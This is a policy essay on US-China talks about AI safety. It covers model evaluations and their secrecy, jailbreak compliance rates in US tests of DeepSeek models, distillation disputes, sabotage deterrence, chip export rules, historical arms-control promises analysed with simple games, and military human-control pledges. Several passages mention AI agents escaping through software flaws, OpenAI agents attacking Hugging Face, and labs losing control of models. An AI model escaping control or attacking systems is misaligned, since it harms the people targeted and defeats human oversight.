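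Secrecy is a more awkward problem between rivals. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain information that a weapon maker would want. Test results can be sensitive too. Help Net Security reported that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Military planners anywhere can now read those figures, although outsiders cannot easily obtain the model without its safeguards.

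AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the network have not settled what to publish. Canada's institute has since argued for being open about aims and methods but withholding dangerous details, such as data on chemical or biological hazards. According to the network's guide, keeping test questions private also keeps the answers out of a model's training data.

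But a government that withholds its test questions asks its rival to trust a score the rival cannot check. China would hardly delay a major release over a bad score on an American test it had never seen. The two governments could reduce this problem by starting with less sensitive subjects. Both want agents that stay within their instructions, and sharing a test for that would reveal far less than sharing a test of whether an agent can design a pathogen.

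### The DeepSeek evaluations

A government may use its safety institute to promote domestic industry. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones. The DeepSeek models generally performed worse and were much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

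Anyone choosing a model would want to know about that 94%, whoever measured it. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that CAISI's job was to help sell American AI. In February, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network (NIST, 2026). Every government agency does this to some extent, but a neutral evaluator would not normally describe its role that way.

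The best reply is that an institute in any country can repeat the tests, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. British findings since then have been less favorable to the United States. In July 2026, AISI reported that the recent open-weight Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found that it trailed the leading closed American models, which is compatible with a shrinking gap.

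Chinese testers cannot check American results so easily, because the most capable American models are closed. At best, the testers can buy access to some of these models, with the safeguards on and the full reasoning hidden. Equal access would require much more from OpenAI and Anthropic than from DeepSeek, and Congress would probably object if either company let Chinese government scientists test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. It would be more realistic for each country to test its own models by an agreed method and then exchange the results, though each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other's report.

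## The case for expecting little from talks between rivals

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a test, they would have to believe each other's results, and many people in both capitals think that would be foolish. American sceptics argue that the United States is ahead and can only lose by talking. Chinese sceptics suspect that Americans who want to slow AI down really want to keep China in second place. Supporters of a binding halt worry that governments will hold meetings instead of stopping anything.

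### The American lead

Trump stated the American case bluntly on 26 September, the day Xi returned to Beijing from their Washington summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and would not be "putting on brakes".

Any useful warning about an AI incident reveals sensitive information. If American officials told China that an agent had escaped through a flaw in common software, Chinese hackers would learn about the flaw, and Chinese engineers would learn roughly what American agents could do. The country with the better models has more to reveal. It also has more to concede, since China wants looser chip controls and can ask for them at each round of talks.

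Some Democrats are wary too. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner, and that he thought a channel on AI would probably involve theft of intellectual property. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that Cold War arms control was a poor guide because nobody could check whether China was keeping a promise about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right about verification, a promise to slow down would restrain only a government that chose to keep it.

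McGuire made a less absolute version of the argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. He predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, but still favoured a narrow dialogue if Washington combined it with "maximum pressure" through export controls. Few American sceptics offer to ease that pressure in return for an agreement.

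Bessent tries to keep the race and the talks separate. On 20 November an interviewer asked him how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while also trying to beat China. He replied that the issue had "two very different" components (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He said that "we must stay ahead" in the race, and that the pledge on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

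A pledge to keep humans in control of military AI can stay separate from the AI race only while it demands little. Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act faster, and Kitsch Liao, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, believes China's army hopes to gain an advantage that way. An officer who has to approve every strike slows the system down, so both armies would have a reason to resist a pledge broad enough to require that approval.

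Bessent also said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, so the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A lead can't protect Americans from an American laboratory that loses control of its models, though it may protect them from foreign ones. The lead may also be shorter than Trump thinks, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Chinese models.

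### The dispute over copied models

American officials believe that Chinese companies are narrowing the gap partly by copying, using a method called distillation. A company puts a very large number of questions to a rival's best model, collects the replies, and trains its own model to imitate them. It doesn't need to see the rival's code or weights.

In September, three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

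The ministry's reply doesn't fully answer the accusation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the agencies were complaining about Chinese companies extracting abilities from other developers' models. Outsiders can't easily establish the facts, because much of the evidence is probably in the American companies' records of who used their models.

If the accusation is true, it supports the sceptics by giving Washington a good reason to refuse any exchange that would let Chinese testers put unlimited questions to an unreleased model. But it also weakens their case, because a Chinese company short of chips can learn from a model that somebody else trained, so chip controls protect the lead less well than their supporters hope. The quarrel could also spread to trade. Beijing has promised to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies, according to The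 Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

### Second place

Chinese officials acknowledge the dangers of AI but distrust the American remedy. Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that foreign systems able to find software flaws and carry out complex hacking posed serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure.

In an essay that month, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and asked Washington to keep its best chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One executive's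 essay was weak evidence of US policy, particularly as Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown on the same day.

The Global Times asked three Chinese researchers to develop the objection. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as determining national security and the future of civilisation. Because a party newspaper chose these three, their views are a better guide to the official argument than to Chinese scholarly opinion in general.

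China has good reason to think that shared limits on AI would favor the United States. If both countries stopped training larger models, American companies would keep the best ones and the United States would keep several times as much compute. Limits on open models would also hurt Chinese companies more, because they rely on cheap open models to win users abroad. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. Before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

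Trump has called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, while Chinese officials believe a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Trump seems to imagine that only the United States would slow down, whereas Chinese officials seem to have a joint limit in mind. Beijing might accept a limit that let China catch up first, but it's hard to picture any American president offering one.

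The suspicion has not kept Beijing away from talks. Two weeks after Guo's remark about fearmongering, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese officials seem to object to particular terms more than to talking.

### A halt instead of a dialogue

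Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international treaty to stop the work, and suggest that nobody should hold more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Anyone who accepts their argument will see little value in an exchange of views, because rival countries can attend meetings and keep training larger models.

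Some supporters of a halt would even argue that summits make matters worse, because a president who can point to talks with Xi may find it easier to tell Congress that a law is unnecessary. Events since September are compatible with this view. On 30 September, less than a week after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Two Senate bills on human responsibility and skills in AI-assisted warfare, introduced in June, have not passed. After Shenzhen, Trump said he would accept "reasonable" regulations but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

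Defenders of dialogue can reply that the talks did not displace a halt, because neither government was offering one. This seems right about Trump, who opposed slowing down before the talks began. It is less convincing about Congress, where members such as Yassamin Ansari want to ban superintelligence and might win more support if the president seemed to be doing nothing.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, tried to combine the two aims by urging officials to use the dialogue itself to discuss the pace of development. The September texts do not prevent this, but officials instructed only to exchange views could not agree to a limit.

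### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists want restraint but don't think it requires an agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They reasoned that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI powerful enough to dominate it. Since every great power could do this to the others, none could safely rush to build superintelligence.

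Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. In their account, a state might begin by spying on a rival's laboratories, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply. Bombing the data centres would come near the end. They thought the great powers were already more or less in this position, and wanted governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

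A threat of this kind needs less trust than a treaty. Each state only has to believe that the other is willing and able to attack, not that it will keep its promises. The threat would also at least partly address Sacks's complaint about verification, because each state would rely on its own spies.

Spies would have difficulty tracking a rival's AI progress, though. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that crosses some threshold looks much like one that doesn't, and the decisive advance might be an idea in a researcher's notebook. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made poor visibility one of their main objections to relying on sabotage in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They also doubted that sabotage would stop a determined rival for long, because a laboratory with backup copies of its model could resume work elsewhere.

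A state that follows MAIM also has to sabotage a rival that has not yet harmed it, whereas nuclear deterrence works if nobody ever attacks. If the state waits too long, the rival may become too strong to stop, so a worried government would want to strike early, even on weak evidence. The target might be a nuclear power that regards the destruction of its data centres as an act of war. Beijing could also mistake an escaped American AI agent in a Chinese laboratory's computers for the sabotage it had been expecting.

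Deterrence doesn't remove the need for talks, because a state has to tell its rival what would provoke an attack and needs a way to explain that a particular intrusion was an accident. Sceptics who prefer deterrence to agreements would therefore still want a working channel for discussing incidents.

Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, VOA reported. If he is right, each state would have reason to stop its own laboratories as well as its rival's, and the threat of sabotage would not be enough.

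### New chip limits before Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Washington had already tightened and loosened its chip controls several times, as Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* recounts. It first banned sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, then in April 2025 required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, but Beijing told its companies to pause their orders.

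The earlier controls covered shipments of chips but left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies worldwide and can cover chips already installed. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI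 Chips* (2026).

The rule's timing may have had more to do with a scandal than with the summit. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had just resigned as head of Nvidia amid revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. But the people in charge of the AI dialogue knew the rule was coming. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, wrote it with the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale took this unusual statement of authorship as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

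Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and that it threatened countermeasures while asking for consultation. The rule did not break any published promise about AI. The September texts on the dialogue do not mention chips, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. The consensus the ministry cited may have been the wider trade truce.

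The presidents met anyway, on the day the rule was due to take effect. Xi told Trump that disagreements they could not resolve immediately "should be managed constructively", The Straits Times reported.

### Pax Silica

The United States was also leading Pax Silica, a coalition launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other members: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they agreed to protect sensitive technologies together and proposed five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to AI security. Its references to "economic coercion" and "non-market policies" are standard diplomatic language for complaints about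 China.

An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared Pax Silica and China's new AI cooperation organisation to the rival military alliances of the Cold War, but gave reasons to doubt the comparison. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Within days of signing it, Australia agreed to hold its own talks with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke to Chinese leaders about cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Singapore had particular reason to maintain ties with both powers, because a day after it signed, the American chip rule named it as a likely smuggling route.

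### Whether the talks failed or survived

Washington went on restricting China despite the presidents' talks, as a sceptic would have predicted, but the two governments also kept talking at the highest level while they competed, as a supporter of dialogue would have predicted. The events of November are therefore poor evidence for choosing between these views. They mainly count against the more hopeful view that talking about AI would make the two countries compete less.

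It is also unclear how much AI safety had to do with the summit's survival, because Xi had other reasons to be patient. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop export controls from escalating and saw Trump as its best option. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but expected no substantive change from summits, and warned against "excessive illusions". China could still retaliate, and the trade truce runs only until January. The incident channel had no published rules and placed no burden on either side, so neither had much reason to abandon it.

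Supporters of dialogue answer that the talks should not depend on the rest of the relationship. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting them to shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) agrees with the sceptics that a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable, but considers a narrow conversation about extreme risks possible. It reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. If so, the two countries' experts may already agree on some of the facts.

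They also answer Trump's point about secrecy by arguing that the leading country can learn from talks too. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. American officials might learn, for instance, how seriously Chinese laboratories test their models. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year, according to the research group Concordia AI.

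The Geneva talks of 2024 suggest that a narrow agenda may not be enough. Brookings blames a mismatch between political and technical delegates, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports private complaints that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. Sending engineers would fix that mismatch but not the disagreement over chip controls. The best evidence that AI safety and chip controls can be kept separate is the New York meeting in September, where China agreed to a dialogue without getting chip controls onto the AI agenda. China agreed before the November rule, so the next meeting of officials will be a harder test.

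## Whether promises between rivals hold when nobody can check them

Governments sometimes keep promises that nobody can check, so David Sacks's complaint that the United States can neither trust China nor verify what it does does not settle whether promises between them would be kept. That depends a lot on what each government would do if it were confident that its rival would hold back, and two simple games show why.

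### Two games

Suppose two states must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. In a stag hunt, each state values the outcome at 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it values the outcome at 3 and the other values it at 0. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Restraint brings 4p on average, and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p must be above two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 50% expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If talks persuade it that the chance is 80%, with the same payoffs and no verification, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back.

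In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state can expect 3p from holding back and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from racing. Racing is always better by 1 + p. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back would race, to get 5 instead of 3. Talk alone therefore achieves nothing in this game, and reassurance makes racing slightly more tempting because it raises p.

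Real rivals face the choice every year, so they can punish cheating. With these payoffs, a side that cheats gains 2 a year until its rival notices, then loses 2 a year if both race from then on. If the rival takes ten years to notice, the punishment has to last more than ten years to leave the cheater worse off, and few leaders look that far ahead.

Even in a stag hunt, promises are less reliable than this makes them sound. A state that intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races, so it too has good reason to promise restraint. The rival needs another reason to believe the promise, such as the state's obvious interest in keeping it.

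### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. None of them carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. They had no agreed inspections. The United States insisted on them, while the Soviet Union wanted a treaty first and verification later. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors might expose how much they had exaggerated their number of usable weapons.

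The promise not to test nuclear weapons had weakened before anyone broke it. President Dwight Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Burr and Montford (2003), editors of a collection of declassified documents on the subject, attribute the moratorium's end to pressure for testing on both sides.

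The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. Herbert Scoville of the CIA told an American meeting that Soviet design work had continued since 1958 and that practical preparations had probably started in the spring of 1961, according to the State Department record *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Americans easily detected the explosions and had announced ten, three of them in the megaton range, by the time they carried out a small underground test of their own that month, according to The American Presidency Project.

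Nobody could hide a test in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union could hide the preparations and get a head start. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the same meeting that these preparations worried him most, because a test ban treaty would not prevent them either. In October he wrote to the secretary of state opposing another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*. A pause in training frontier models would have a similar weakness, since engineers could use the time to design the next model and install the chips.

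### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. American officials therefore thought they had little to lose if the Soviet Union cheated.

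The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning. It hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian developer of drugs and vaccines that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute lasted for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

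It isn't clear which of the two games the Soviet leaders thought they were playing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were cheating too. If the leaders thought the same, they were racing out of fear, and proof of American restraint might have changed their minds. But if they wanted weapons that their rival lacked, such proof would only have encouraged them.

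### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, largely matched him eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992. The two sides did not put these promises in a treaty. Gorbachev proposed negotiating one with verification, but the United States was not ready to do so, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

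Both sides had their own reasons to get rid of these weapons. According to NTI, a nuclear security research organisation, the American military's joint staff had concluded that nuclear artillery was expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and its generals were already removing warheads from most of the outlying republics. In Azerbaijan, an opposition movement had tried to seize some.

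The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003. The Russian record is harder to establish. In 2004 Russia claimed to have cut its tactical arsenal by 75%, but it had never said how many weapons it started with. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives 1991 estimates ranging from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. A 75% cut would have left between 3,000 and about 5,400 weapons.

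The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would put some warheads in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean somewhere far from the ships and missiles that could use the warheads. The Russians meant any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including stores at naval bases.

Six months after claiming the 75% cut, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound. Sokov and Potter think it nevertheless kept destroying weapons and finished two or three years later. They put the total reduction on both sides at 25,000 weapons or more, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. Russia had around 1,480 warheads for tactical systems in mid-2025, according to an estimate in the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. Russia probably kept destroying the old weapons because it still had little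 use for them.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They did not give up spying for national security.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, has the best-known figures on what happened next. FireEye examined 72 groups it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. The number of break-ins active in a month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese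 Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

However, the fall in Chinese intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten a month since the autumn of 2015, so most of the fall had come before the agreement could have had much effect. FireEye attributed the fall to several causes. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Security companies had begun to expose Chinese hackers, and the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. In the weeks before Xi's visit, Washington was openly preparing sanctions. MIT Technology Review reported that some Obama officials took the numbers as proof that their pressure had worked. The figures can't show whether it did, because the causes overlapped.

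The figures may also overstate the fall, because FireEye relied largely on what it saw while working for its customers and would have missed hackers who had become better at hiding. It still caught 13 groups breaking into companies' networks after the agreement. It often couldn't tell whether those groups had broken the promise, because stolen navigation technology, for instance, might serve an air force or a manufacturer.

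The improvement did not last. In December 2018, during a trade war, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said China had violated the 2015 agreement. China denied the accusations.

### Why some promises lasted longer

| Promise | Reasons to comply anyway | Would a breach show? | Harm from being cheated | Result |
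|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Mixed; both sides had people eager to test | The explosion would, the preparations mostly would not | A lost head start in weapons design | Lasted nearly three years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Strong in Washington, weak in Moscow | Rarely; a weapons laboratory can pass for a medical one | Small, as Washington saw it | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
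| Tactical nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | Strong on both sides | Partly; stores and destruction stayed out of sight | Small; both kept thousands of long-range weapons | Mostly kept, on the available evidence |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Moderate while sanctions threatened | Often, through security companies | Serious for companies, bearable for the state | Intrusions stayed low for a time, then returned |

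Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but a government's own interest in complying seems to have mattered most. Russia kept cutting tactical nuclear weapons after it had disowned its promise to do so, while the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty on biological weapons. Visibility mainly affected how long cheating could continue. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 were obvious within days, but the biological weapons programme outlasted three Soviet leaders.

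The harm a state would suffer if its rival cheated probably does more to explain why governments make such promises than why they keep them. If a state that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, the expected value of restraint is 4p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that its rival also holds back. Restraint is then the better choice when p exceeds one-half, rather than two-thirds. Governments can therefore accept a promise from a rival they only half trust, as long as they could survive its being broken. This made the Biological Weapons Convention easy for the United States to sign, but it gave the Soviet Union no reason to comply.

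The withdrawals of 1991 suggest that promises can matter even if states keep only those that suit them. Gorbachev had good reasons to remove his weapons, but he would have found it harder to order deep cuts if the Americans had kept theirs in Europe. When each side's interest in restraint depends on what the other does, as in a stag hunt, a promise can help a state adopt the restraint it already wanted.

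### The pledge on nuclear weapons

The Lima pledge, that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, fits neither game very well. A president has a selfish reason to keep that decision for himself, because a machine that started a nuclear war by mistake would destroy his own country too. If China handed the decision to software, the United States would gain little by doing the same. Each side would probably keep the pledge even if it suspected the other of breaking it, so the pledge is fairly reliable but changes little.

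One important exception is a state that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders, which may want retaliation to follow automatically. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for roughly this purpose, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States and more reason to fear a first strike, so it might be tempted to build something similar.

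Two months before Lima, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding declaration that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it (Fortune, 2024). It then accepted the narrower pledge with Biden, which Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, described as the first agreement of its kind between the two countries. Beijing may have disliked the breadth of the Seoul text, or just preferred to deal with Washington directly.

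Since then, outside experts have mostly asked for detail. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that Trump and Xi order their governments to work out implementation and verification, and invite other nuclear powers to join. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, wanted experts to take over the discussion of AI in nuclear operations. Neither government has publicly reported taking either step.

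### What counts as a major military action

The pledge that Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen is much harder to interpret because the two governments still have to decide what its terms mean, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. China's account doesn't clarify them. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

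The two governments could define a major action by its target, and agree that machines must never choose by themselves to attack crewed ships and aircraft, satellites, command centres or anything connected with nuclear weapons. This would be easier to apply than a definition based on consequences, which nobody knows in advance. A definition based on size, such as the number of weapons or troops involved, could miss important attacks. One drone that sank a crewed patrol boat near Taiwan could start a war, while a thousand drones might attack empty trenches for a week without changing much.

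They would also have to decide what the human must approve. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. Requiring confirmation of every strike would rule out guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Warships have carried such guns since about 1980, and both navies would refuse to give them up. Requiring approval only for the whole operation would permit almost everything. The Pentagon's existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

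A workable rule might let machines act alone against incoming missiles but require an officer's approval before they attack people or crewed vehicles. The officer would need enough time to consider the decision, information besides the machine's recommendation, and the authority to say no.

### Why armies may comply, and why they may not

Both governments have reasons apart from the pledge to keep humans involved. Generals want weapons they can control, and Xi has spent years tightening his personal control over the Chinese army. He is unlikely to want software that could start a fight with the United States before anyone in Beijing knew. Brookings points out that each AI-enabled system an army adds creates more opportunities for an encounter to become a crisis. Brookings divides such a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A human who missed the first mistake could still prevent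 a war by holding back the response.

AI advice can also vary unpredictably from model to model. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports an experiment in which two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, were more likely than models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to recommend that states pursue nuclear weapons. The experiment doesn't show how any military system would behave in a war, but it gives commanders in either country a reason to ask where a recommendation came from.

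Battlefield speed is the main pressure in the other direction. Suppose a thousand drones each find one possible target a minute, and an officer needs 30 seconds to judge each target. The army would need 500 officers working on this full-time. With fewer officers, the drones would have to wait, and an enemy whose drones did not wait would hit more targets. Jamming adds to the pressure because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an officer's approval.

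Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to Ukraine when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, and said the military would test autonomous systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). His remark that "the pace of war" was changing too fast was a complaint about how slowly the Pentagon buys weapons. The speech is evidence that the United States wants far more autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that Hegseth wants to remove human control over them.

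Speed matters much less when deciding to begin a major operation, because preparation usually takes days or weeks. A pledge limited to that decision would probably hold for the same reasons as the nuclear pledge. A pledge covering individual targets might hold in peacetime, when an accidental attack would hurt both sides and the situation resembles a stag hunt. In a war where faster machines gave an advantage, it would look more like a prisoner's dilemma, and neither army could see whether an officer had approved the other's strikes. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, the two governments can't easily tell which decisions most need a human.

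### What would show that a pledge is holding

The absence of a war started by software would prove little, because neither army is known to have planned one. Evidence is useful only if it would look different when one side was cheating. FireEye could measure a fall in hacking because it had counted break-ins before the promise, whereas Russia's 75% was almost meaningless without a starting figure. The two armies would therefore need to describe, at least in general terms, what they already allow machines to do without approval.

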